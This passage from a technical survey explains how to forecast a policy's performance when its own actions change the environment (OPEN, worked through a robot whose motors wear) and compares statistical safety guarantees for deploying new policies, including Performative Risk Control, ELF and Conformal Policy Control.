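Suppose the logging policy chooses running over walking on a random 20% of days, and the candidate would choose it on 90%. Each run cuts all later returns by 1%. There is one decision a day, so the importance ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for a day of running and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for a day of walking.

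In 100 logged days, about 20 changes follow a run and multiply returns by 0.99, and about 80 follow a walk and leave returns alone. The plain average is a daily factor of 0.998. With the weights, it is

$$\frac{20\times4.5\times0.99+80\times0.125\times1}{100}=0.991.$$

This is the right factor for a robot that runs on 90% of days. The two factors are almost the same, but over 200 days they lead to very different forecasts. The totals below assume the motors start unworn, when running earns 10 and walking earns 8.

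| | Daily factor | Left after 200 days | Total over 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate, unweighted forecast | 0.998 | 67% | 1,617 |
| Candidate, weighted forecast | 0.991 | 16% | 910 |
| Logging policy, if it stays | 0.998 | 67% | 1,386 |

The unweighted forecast favours the candidate by 231. With the weighted forecast, the operator would see that switching loses 476.

The forecast doesn't require knowing how much of the decline was due to wear and how much to rust. If rust also cut returns by a fixed percentage each day, both factors would include it, and the weighted factor would still describe how returns change under the candidate. An operator who knows that all the drift is external can leave out $\rho_i$, which makes the forecast less noisy.

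### Noisy inputs

The example used the true daily factors. OPEN has to estimate them by regression, with the candidate's performance in one episode as the input and the corrected performance in the next episode as the target. In the simplest case, the relationship is a line through the origin, $J_{i+1}=\theta J_i$ on average, and θ is 0.991 for the robot.

We don't have the true input $J_i$, however, only the estimate $\hat J_i$. Noise in the target of a regression averages out as data accumulate, but noise in the input does not. It spreads the inputs out without spreading the targets to match, so the fitted line comes out too flat. If the noise in the input is unrelated to the noise in the target, the fitted slope approaches

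$$\theta\times\frac{\text{average of }J_i^2}{\text{average of }J_i^2+\text{variance of the noise}}.$$

Suppose performance is about 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The fraction is 100/125, so the estimated slope is 0.79 instead of 0.991. More data would reduce the uncertainty around this estimate without correcting the error. A forecast with this slope would predict that the robot loses 90% of its returns in ten days, when the true loss is 9%.

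Chandak and colleagues use this formula to explain why plain regression fails, but it doesn't quite fit their method. The same actions determine both the ratio $\rho_i$, which appears in the target, and the noise in $\hat J_i$, so the noise in the target is related to the noise in $\hat J_i$. In the robot example, this makes the naive slope about 0.971, which is still too low and would leave 0.3% of returns after 200 days instead of 16%. If walking earned 10 and running 8, the naive slope would be 1.014 and the forecast would rise. The naive slope can therefore be too steep or too flat, though the plain formula predicts only a slope that is too flat.

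### The previous episode as an instrument

Economists and other researchers who study causes handle this kind of problem with an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the noisy input but not with its noise. In OPEN, the candidate's estimated performance in the previous episode, $\hat J_{i-1}$, can serve as this variable. If performance changes gradually, good episodes tend to follow good ones, so $\hat J_{i-1}$ contains information about $J_i$. The paper assumes that this correlation is not zero.

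Chandak and colleagues prove that $\hat J_{i-1}$ is uncorrelated with the noise in $\hat J_i$, even though what happens in one episode affects the next. An episode can change the environment of the next one, but given that environment, importance sampling is correct on average regardless of what happened in the previous episode. Unlike SPIN's theorem, this one does not require independent episodes.

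The regression then has two stages. OPEN first predicts $\hat J_i$ from $\hat J_{i-1}$, which gives a smoother version of the input, and then fits the corrected target to that smoother version. For straight lines through zero, the two stages reduce to one formula:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}}{\sum_i \hat J_{i-1}\,\hat J_i}.$$

The naive regression has $\hat J_i^2$ in the denominator, where the squared noise does not average out. Here each product combines estimates from different episodes, so the noise does average out. The denominator's average is that of $\hat J_{i-1}J_i$, and the numerator's average is θ times that, so their ratio is θ. Theorem 3 of the paper states that if both stages are linear, the estimate converges to the true θ as the number of episodes grows.

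The robot example shows a gap in this result. The proof divides by the long-run average of $\hat J_{i-1}\hat J_i$, which must not shrink to zero. If every run permanently wears down the motors, returns do shrink to zero, and later days add almost nothing to either sum. Convergence with unlimited data is therefore of little use when the damage is permanent. The theorem suits drift that keeps performance moving within some range, such as a user whose interest fades and recovers.

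### Importance ratios that multiply

With one decision per episode, the largest ratio in the robot example is 4.5. If the robot made ten such decisions in an episode and ran every time, the ratio would be 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. The candidate would run all ten times in 35% of its episodes, but the logging policy would do so in about one episode in ten million, so a log of 2,000 episodes would almost certainly contain no example.

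OPEN corrects both the score and the drift, so it multiplies the ratios for two consecutive episodes. Two episodes of ten runs each would give a weight of about 12 trillion. Even with one decision per episode, a few pairs of days dominate the regression. The table shows the four possible pairs, starting from unworn motors.

| Logged pair of days | Share of pairs | Corrected target, $\rho_i\hat J_{i+1}$ | Actual return on second day | Combined ratio, $\rho_i\rho_{i+1}$ |
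|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 4% | 200.5 | 9.90 | 20.25 |
| Run, walk | 16% | 4.5 | 7.92 | 0.56 |
| Walk, run | 16% | 5.6 | 10.00 | 0.56 |
| Walk, walk | 64% | 0.1 | 8.00 | 0.02 |

The corrected targets have the right average, 9.71, but no single target is close to it. More than four fifths of that average comes from the 4% of pairs in which the robot ran twice.

Chandak and colleagues reduce this noise by weighting the regression's squared errors instead of its targets. The target for the second stage becomes the actual return $G_{i+1}$, and the regression minimises

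$$\sum_i \frac{\rho_i\,\rho_{i+1}}{\sum_j \rho_j\,\rho_{j+1}}\big(\theta\,\bar J_i-G_{i+1}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar J_i$ is the smoothed input. The first stage works the same way, with $G_i$ as its target and weights based on $\rho_i$. All targets now lie between 7.92 and 10, and the ratios determine only how much each pair counts. No weight can exceed 1. Theorem 4 states that this version also converges to the true θ.

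Weighting the errors can't make up for episodes missing from the log. A common rule of thumb is to estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by dividing the number of observations by the average squared ratio. In the robot example, 2,000 logged episodes with one decision each have an effective size of about 121 pairs. The effective size falls to 7 with two decisions per episode and to less than one with three.

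### The simulations

The theorems do not fully cover the version of OPEN that Chandak and colleagues tested. They found that noise made $\hat J_{i-1}$ a weak instrument, so they replaced it with the actual return and a less noisy estimate of the candidate's performance. They also predicted each episode from many earlier ones (400, according to their reported settings), whereas the theorems cover only a single previous episode. To forecast further ahead, OPEN uses each prediction as an input for the next.

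Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials for each speed of drift in four simulations: the robot, the car that weakens with use, the diabetes patient and the air ambulances. The ambulance simulation has four ambulances, 34 zones and three levels of urgency. In each trial, the methods used 2,000 episodes from the logging policy to predict the candidate's returns over the next 200. To find the correct answer, they copied the simulated environment at the end of the log and averaged the candidate's returns over 30 possible futures.

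The experiments compared OPEN with three other methods. One ignores drift, one fits a curve to past performance, and one uses importance sampling on only the last 400 episodes. The errors appear in charts without exact values. OPEN did best in most settings, and the bias of the method that ignores drift grew as the drift got faster. When drift was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied so much between trials that its mean squared error rose. In simulations with only external drift, the method that ignores drift did best when the drift speed was zero.

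In the simulated switch from mostly walking to more running, OPEN predicted the faster decline that followed, which a curve fitted to past data could not have done.

The results don't show how much of OPEN's advantage comes from correcting for the drift. As with the diabetes patient, OPEN also beat curve fitting on a version of the robot whose returns fluctuated for outside reasons, where that correction isn't needed. Chandak and colleagues explain the advantage by curve fitting's sensitivity to its settings and by the way OPEN predicts each episode from recent ones, which extrapolates better than a sum of waves. Their sensitivity tests varied the number of past episodes and the number of waves, but a version of OPEN without the second correction would have tested that correction's contribution more directly.

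The logging policies also helped keep the ratios small. For the car, the patient and the ambulances, the logging policy was an even mix of the candidate and random choice. It took every action at least half as often as the candidate would, so no single decision could have a ratio above 2. A company whose old policy rarely does what the new one would do faces much larger ratios, as in the robot example.

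### Wear that shows only at breakdown

Chandak and colleagues give an example in which their assumption fails. A motor in an industrial system wears out without affecting performance until it breaks, and then performance collapses. A new motor and one that is about to break perform equally well today, so current performance is not enough to predict how performance will change.

Suppose the robot's motors work perfectly for 1,000 runs and then fail permanently. After 2,000 logged days with runs on 20% of them, the robot has run about 400 times and its returns have not declined. Even with perfect estimates, OPEN would estimate a daily factor of 1 and forecast a return of 9,800 for the candidate over the next 1,000 days, compared with 8,400 for the logging policy. But the candidate runs the robot on 90% of days, so it would use up the remaining 600 runs in about 667 days and earn only about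 6,500. Under the logging policy, the motors would last another 3,000 days.

More past performances wouldn't help, because they are all the same. An operator would need another source of evidence, such as a vibration sensor or records from motors that have already broken. With the same hidden wear, a forecast for the next 200 days would be correct, so the danger depends on how far ahead the operator forecasts.

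Patients and users can also have hidden thresholds. Bacteria might become resistant to an antibiotic while infections still clear up, and a subscriber might grow more annoyed but keep clicking on the same things until they cancel.

### A forecast without a confidence interval

A safety test needs a lower bound on the candidate's performance, but OPEN gives only a single estimate. Chandak and colleagues write that using OPEN as it stands in safety-critical settings would be "irresponsible". They add that a practitioner may face a hard choice between methods that give confidence intervals but assume a stationary environment and one that allows for drift but gives no interval.

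The worked example shows how much an interval would matter. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors in the daily factor compound. If the estimate were 0.993 instead of 0.991, the forecast for day 200 would be 25% of the original return instead of 16%.

By a rough calculation, 2,000 logged days would not come close to that precision, even if the motors' wear stayed constant. With the ratios in the targets, the estimated factor has a standard error of about 0.16. Weighting the errors cuts this to about 0.01, but a factor that is too low by 0.01 leaves 2% after 200 days, and one that is too high by 0.01 leaves 122%. The instruments that Chandak and colleagues used in practice may do better than the simple one used here. However, they warn that any instrument only weakly linked to the input can make the estimate very unstable, because the denominator of the formula is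 then close to zero.

All this noise comes from the reweighting, since the returns in the example have no randomness of their own. An engineer who compared the robot's returns on two successive runs would see the 1% loss immediately. OPEN's estimate is much noisier because it doesn't use a model of the wear. Chandak and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge of the environment could reduce the variance, but leave that to future work.

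### Intervals and control in other work

The OPEN paper also lists extending the method from forecasting to choosing policies as future work. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (Chandak, 2022), a doctoral thesis covering both SPIN and OPEN, offers a safety guarantee for drift that varies smoothly, but only evaluation for active and hybrid drift.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) provides confidence intervals for a policy's performance in the current period. It assumes that rewards change only at known times, such as the start of each week, and that past actions don't affect how they change. The method uses old data to predict the reward for each action, then uses new data to correct the predictions. If the old data are misleading, the correction is larger and the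 estimate is less precise, but the estimate is still unbiased in large samples. The method needs some data from the current period, and an operator has no such data for an environment that a candidate policy has yet to bring about.

The seasonal estimator of Shimizu and colleagues predicts how well a policy will perform in the future, and they extend it to choose a policy for a future date. They let the reward depend on the person, the action and the time, but not on the policy's earlier actions. The method therefore couldn't distinguish a recommender that tires its users from one whose users tire for other reasons.

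Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) study control when the agent's own history causes the change, in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*. In their model, a user's context, such as their current tastes, depends on the whole interaction so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with length, so the paper assumes that a few running totals determine how the context changes. Its learning algorithm has a regret bound, and a practical version worked on a recommendation task built from film ratings, in which users' behaviour responds to what they see.

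That algorithm is optimistic, meaning it favours actions that might turn out well given the remaining uncertainty. Optimism is a good way to learn, but it leads the agent to try actions before there is evidence that they are safe. The bandit algorithms of Seznec et al. and Genalti et al. also learn by acting, and their guarantees limit the total loss over many rounds rather than the risk of replacing a working policy.

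## High-confidence guarantees when deployment feeds back

OPEN gives no confidence interval, but statistical guarantees exist for simpler kinds of feedback: when people respond to a decision threshold, when a prediction affects someone's life years later, and when a system's choices determine what data it collects. None of the three methods below covers damage that builds up from one deployment to the next.

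### Loosening a safe threshold in steps

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict each applicant's risk of default. It approves low-risk applications automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The system has a threshold λ between 0 and 1, and it approves nobody automatically at λ = 1 and more people as λ falls. The loss is 1 if an automatically approved applicant then falls seriously behind on payments, and 0 otherwise. Applicants may change their applications to get approved, so the lender can't tell from today's applicants how risky a lower threshold would be.

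*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts at the safe threshold and lowers it in steps. Let $R(\lambda,\lambda')$ be the expected loss of threshold $\lambda'$ on the population that results from deploying $\lambda$. The aim is to keep the risk of each deployed threshold on its own population, $R(\lambda_t,\lambda_t)$, at or below a limit $r$. The probability of exceeding $r$ in even one round should be at most $\alpha$.

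In round t, the lender collects n cases under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$. It then computes $\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)$, the average loss that a lower threshold λ would have had on those cases, and moves to the lowest λ for which

$$\underbrace{\hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)}_{\text{measured loss}}+\underbrace{c}_{\text{confidence width}}+\underbrace{\tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)}_{\text{guard}}\;\le\; r.$$

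The confidence width c allows for sampling error, and the guard allows for people's response to the change. For example, suppose the limit is 0.3, the current threshold is 0.9, c is 0.03 and τ is 1. If a threshold of 0.8 would have had a loss of 0.15 on the current applicants, the total is 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.28, so the lender may adopt it. If a threshold of 0.75 would have had a loss of 0.18, the total is 0.18 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.36, which is over the limit.

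The step is safe if τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity ε. Here ε limits how far the distribution of losses can move per unit change in the threshold, so people's response can raise the average loss by at most ε times the step. Unless the measured loss is off by more than c,

$$\begin{aligned}R(\lambda_t,\lambda_t)&\le R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda_t)+\varepsilon(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda_t)\\&\le \hat R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda_t)+c+\varepsilon(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda_t)\\&\le r-(\tau-\varepsilon)(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda_t)\;\le\; r.\end{aligned}$$

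In the example, if ε is 0.8, the response to the step from 0.9 to 0.8 can add at most 0.08, so the true risk is at most 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.26. The method fixes the maximum number of rounds T in advance and allows each round an error rate of α/T, so the total error rate is at most α.

Repeated retraining converges only if the sensitivity is small enough, whereas this method works with any finite sensitivity as long as the operator knows an upper limit on it. But it also requires that raising the threshold never increase the loss on any case, and that the safest threshold have no loss at all, whatever the population. The lender must also know how every sampled applicant would have turned out, including those a reviewer rejected, and real lenders often don't.

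### The number of rounds

A large guard makes the steps small. The operator chooses a slack s, and the final risk should be no more than s below the limit, since an overly cautious threshold would send too many applications to reviewers. The method stops when the next step would be no larger than

$$\Delta=\frac{s-2c}{2\tau}.$$

Each earlier step is larger than Δ, so the number of rounds is at most the width of the range of thresholds divided by Δ, rounded up. Hoeffding's inequality gives one version of the confidence width, $c=\sqrt{\ln(2T/\alpha)/(2n)}$. Since c depends on T and T depends on Δ, the method solves for them together.

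Suppose each round has 5,000 samples, the total error rate is 0.05, the slack is 0.1, and thresholds range from 0 to 1.

| Guard τ | Confidence width | Smallest step before stopping | Most rounds needed | Most samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 21 | 105,000 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 45 | 225,000 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 94 | 470,000 |

These are upper limits, and a run may end sooner if the early steps are large. With only 1,000 samples per round, no number of rounds meets the conditions for any of these guards, so the method would return the safe threshold.

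Each round also takes time, so a lender that waits a year per round to see who defaults would need up to 94 years with a guard of 2.

### The credit-default experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on real credit data with simulated responses. Any applicant who could get approved by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming any less likely to default. The loss limit was 0.3, the slack was 0.082, the error rate was 10%, and each round had 2,000 samples.

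The calculated upper limit on the sensitivity was 1.38. With a guard of 2, almost every run ended with a risk between 0.218 and 0.3, as intended. A guard of 1 worked equally well, although it is below 1.38. The failure rate exceeded 10% only when the guard was somewhere below 0.5, so the calculated limit was probably much higher than necessary for this population.

They could calculate a limit because they had written the rule for how applicants responded. A real lender would have to estimate that limit, and Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough guard.

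A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses instead of the overall average. The guard then has to be at least ten times the sensitivity, because a shift concentrated in the worst tenth of cases changes their average ten times as much as it changes the overall average. Defaults were much rarer in this experiment, which reduced the sensitivity to about 0.2, so a guard of 2.05 was enough.

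### A guard that is too small

If τ is below the true sensitivity, the guarantee fails, but the inequalities above still limit the damage. The measured loss cannot be negative, so no step can be larger than r/τ. Substituting this into the last line gives

$$R(\lambda_t,\lambda_t)\le r+(\varepsilon-\tau)\frac{r}{\tau}=\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\,r.$$

If the guard is set to half the true sensitivity, the risk could therefore reach twice the limit, but the probability that it goes no higher is again at least 1 − α.

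The next round of data would probably reveal the mistake, but the published algorithm would not correct it, because it only lowers the threshold. If the measured loss at the current threshold is already above the limit, no lower threshold qualifies, so the algorithm stops and returns the current threshold, which is too risky. An operator would need a separate rule for raising the threshold again.

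Earlier rounds may also fail to show that a large response is coming. Suppose few applicants change their applications until the threshold falls below 0.6, when a website starts selling instructions. The measured response would be small in every round before that, and then the losses could jump. If the jump is abrupt, no finite sensitivity describes it and no guard is large enough.

The guarantee tolerates some delay in people's response, because the theorem also keeps $R(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda_t)$, the new threshold's risk before anyone has responded, below the limit. If the population is a changing mix of its old and new forms, its risk is a weighted average of the risks before and after the response, which are both below the limit. But the lender must wait for the population to settle before collecting data for the next round, because the guard covers the response to only one step. The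 guarantee does not allow for external drift, such as a recession between rounds.

### Delayed effects of a prediction

A lending decision can affect an applicant's finances for years. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), a Seldonian algorithm for limiting harm from such delayed effects. The operator sets a floor for the average later outcome of each protected group, and a new classifier must not bring any group's average below its floor. If each floor is the group's average outcome under the existing classifier, this is a form of safe policy improvement with people's later welfare as the performance measure.

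ELF doesn't need a formula for how predictions affect people. It learns from a log that records each person's features X, the old classifier's prediction Ŷ and a later outcome I, such as the person's savings rate after two years. If β is the old classifier and π the new one, it estimates the outcome under π by

$$\hat I=\frac{\pi(\hat Y\mid X)}{\beta(\hat Y\mid X)}\,I.$$

This is importance sampling with one decision per person, and it requires the old classifier to have made its predictions at random with known probabilities. ELF then applies the usual Seldonian split and safety test to check that each group would stay above its floor.

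ELF's comparison with the old classifier is slightly less rigorous than SPIN's, which also allows for uncertainty about the safe policy. When ELF takes its floor from the log, it treats the old classifier's measured average as exact, although the true average could be higher.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifiers predicted whether each person would get a full-time job. The later outcomes were artificial. In the main experiment, each was 0.9 times the prediction plus 0.1 times a random number whose average depended on the person's race. The researchers required that neither Black nor White youth do worse than under the old classifier, with an allowed error rate of 10% for each group.

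In 500 trials, ELF never returned a classifier that failed the requirement for either group. Other fairness methods, designed to equalise measures such as error rates between groups, always failed it for Black youth. With 1,000 people in the data, ELF's classifiers were 83% accurate and the other methods' were over 90% accurate, but the gap narrowed with more data. ELF returned no solution with fewer than 1,000 people, and it found one 91% of the time with 4,096. It needed more data when predictions had less influence on the outcome.

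### Whether the effects can accumulate

ELF can include any effect that reaches a person before the outcome is measured. If the savings rate is recorded after two years, for example, ELF can include effects that build up over those two years. But the theorem assumes that a given prediction has the same effect on a given person whichever classifier made it. It also assumes that the people in the data are drawn independently from one fixed population.

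These assumptions exclude many ways in which one deployment could affect the next. Suppose a random half of a town's applicants got loans under the old classifier. Two years later, those with loans save 6% of their income and those without save 2%, for an average of 4%. A new classifier that would give loans to 80% of applicants would have an estimated average of 5.2%. But if the extra lending pushes up house prices and lowers everyone's savings rate by 1.5 percentage points, the true average will be 3.7%. With enough data, ELF would approve, with high confidence, a classifier that leaves people worse off than the old one did.

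Applicants who return cause a similar problem. A refusal this year may damage someone's credit record and lead to another refusal next year. The importance ratio corrects only for the first prediction, and the new classifier will classify people whose records the old one affected.

Weber and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed between data collection and deployment. They add that this condition is harder to meet when outcomes take a long time to observe. Their experiment couldn't test the effect of such a change because it computed each person's outcome only from that person's own prediction and random noise.

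### Limiting how far a policy departs from a safe one

A Seldonian algorithm either accepts its candidate or returns no solution. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a method for deploying a compromise between a candidate $\pi_c$ and a safe policy $\pi_s$. The candidate can come from any training process. For a cap b, the compromise chooses action a in situation x with probability proportional to

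$$\min\big\{\pi_c(a\mid x),\; b\,\pi_s(a\mid x)\big\}.$$

A very small cap gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the candidate. A language model has too many possible responses to calculate all their probabilities, so the system can instead draw responses from one of the two policies and discard some at random. This takes extra computation but no retraining.

The method uses the safe policy's past data to choose the cap. It uses importance weights to estimate how often each compromise would break a safety rule, and adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Starting from the smallest cap, it raises the cap until this adjusted risk exceeds the operator's limit, then keeps the last cap that stayed within the limit. It ignores any larger cap whose estimated risk falls below the limit again, because such a result could be due to chance.

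Suppose the safe policy makes the robot run on 20% of days and the candidate makes it run on 90%. In 100 days under the safe policy, the robot ran on 20 days and fell twice, both times while running. The operator will accept falls on at most 10% of days.

| Cap b | Days spent running | Adjusted fall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 67% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 11.5% |
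| 4.5 | 90% | 12.9% |

Among these caps, the method would choose 1. With a finer search it would choose about 1.11, and the robot would run on 69% of days.

### An average guarantee

The theorem limits the expected loss of the chosen policy. For losses between 0 and 1 and a limit r, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le r+\max(r,1-r)\,\eta,$$

where η limits the average percentage change in the chosen cap when one data point replaces another. With r = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem requires that the safe policy's own risk be at most r and that the adjusted risk at the smallest cap pass the test.

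The expectation is an average over possible data sets as well as over situations. A method could choose a policy with a 1% risk from nine data sets out of ten and a policy with a 91% risk from the tenth, and its average risk would still be 10%. A Seldonian guarantee with a 5% error rate would not allow this. A limit on the average risk gives only a weak bound on the probability of a high risk. If the average is at most 10%, the chance of a policy with a risk of 50% or more is at most 20%. To be 95% sure by this argument alone that the risk is below 10%, the operator would have to limit the average risk to 0.5%.

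In return, an average guarantee usually allows a less cautious policy. The paper compares its general approach with a high-probability method on the task of removing doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. Both kept the share of false claims within the limit, but the approach with the average guarantee kept more of the true ones.

In later rounds, the data come from several policies, each trained on the results of earlier ones. The theorem covers this case if the importance weights are exact, but these take too long to compute because they involve every possible ordering of the data. The working version therefore approximates them by treating all past policies as a single mixture.

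### Changed actions and changed dynamics

*Conformal Policy Control* assumes a stationary environment, where the policy can change which actions the system takes but not what those actions lead to. The paper says that operators may need to recalibrate if the distribution of situations shifts. If running more often wears the robot's motors and raises its chance of falling on a run from 10% to 20%, then running on 69% of days leads to falls on about 14% of days. Data collected while the robot mostly walked could not have shown this increase.

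In the experiments, the model's choices affected its later training data but not which choices broke the safety rules. In one, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols, a simplified version of protein design. Without a limit on infeasible sequences, they eventually made up more than 80% of its proposals. The method kept this share near the chosen limit, and moderate limits (above 60%) led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a learner chose which records from three data sets to add to its training data. The method kept rule violations at the 20% limit while the learner's predictions improved.

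### Comparing the guarantees

| | Performative Risk Control | ELF | Conformal Policy Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What deployment may change | The population, in response to the current threshold | Each person's later outcome, through their own prediction | The actions the system takes |
| What the operator must know | A limit on the sensitivity, and a threshold with no loss | The old classifier's probabilities, and people's later outcomes | A policy with acceptable risk, and each policy's probabilities |
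| What the method guarantees | Risk within a limit in every round, with a chosen probability | Each group's average outcome above a floor, with a chosen probability | Average risk within a limit, plus an allowance for unstable choices |

Only *Performative Risk Control* evaluates a new rule on the population that the rule itself brings about. But it compares the risk with a fixed limit, not with the safe policy's performance. In the lending example, having a person review every application has no loss by this measure, so any lower threshold is at best equally good. Lowering the threshold reduces the reviewers' work, but the guarantee doesn't measure that benefit. *Conformal Policy Control* likewise limits the risk of violating a constraint, and a policy within that limit could still earn less reward than the safe one.

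### Lasting effects over many steps

The robot whose motors wear out permanently breaks the assumptions of all three methods. Performative Risk Control's guard depends only on how much the policy changes, but here it would also have to grow with the length of the deployment. Suppose each run lowers all later returns by 0.1, and the operator raises the share of running days from zero to 10%. The robot's daily returns will have fallen by about 1 after 100 days and by about 2 after 200, although the policy changed only once. There may also be no safe setting to return to, because walking on worn motors earns less than it did at the start.

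Guarantees are also harder to obtain when a policy makes a series of decisions. An early decision changes which situations arise later, so the log does not contain what would have happened under another policy. The operator then needs either a model of the environment or importance ratios, which can become enormous. By contrast, a lender that makes one decision per applicant and knows how each applicant turned out can calculate the loss under any threshold without importance sampling.

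In recent work on part of this problem, Wang and colleagues compare each policy in its own environment and prove a simple condition under which an apparent improvement must be real. If a simulator estimates every policy's performance, including the environment's response, to within e of the true value, then any simulated improvement of more than 2e is a real improvement. For example, if e is 0.5, a simulated gain of 1.2 means a real gain of at least 0.2. An operator who could establish e could use this condition as a safety test.

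The simulator has to be accurate for the policies under consideration, not just on average. Wang and colleagues show this with a simulator that ranks every policy correctly except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps. With 101 policies evenly spaced between 0 and 1, the average error is only 0.0002. But if the learning process always proposes replacing the better of the two swapped policies with the worse one, every proposed change is harmful and passes the simulator's check.

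*InvEvolve* (2026) studies inventory policies that a language model proposes. Its main theorem guarantees that, under the paper's assumptions, the policy deployed in each period is with high probability no worse than a baseline. This is close to the usual goal of safe policy improvement, repeated over many periods. The paper also bounds the total gap to the best policy that its method could certify as safe, with a term for differences between replayed data and actual deployment. This term helps an operator only if its size is known. For example, if empty shelves drive customers away for good, replaying demand from a period with full shelves would not show how many customers a policy that keeps less stock would lose.

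*SafeAdapt* (2026) is about agents that must keep learning as their environment or goals change. It finds a region of policy parameters that provably meet the safety constraints on a set of demonstration data, and moves every later update back into that region. In two small grid worlds, agents could learn a new task while remaining provably safe on the original one. The guarantee applies to the distribution of the demonstration data, so it would not cover new situations that the updated policy creates.

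The results from Chen and Huang and Mandal apply when a policy changes the environment's transition rules, but they don't include a test that an operator could run before deployment.
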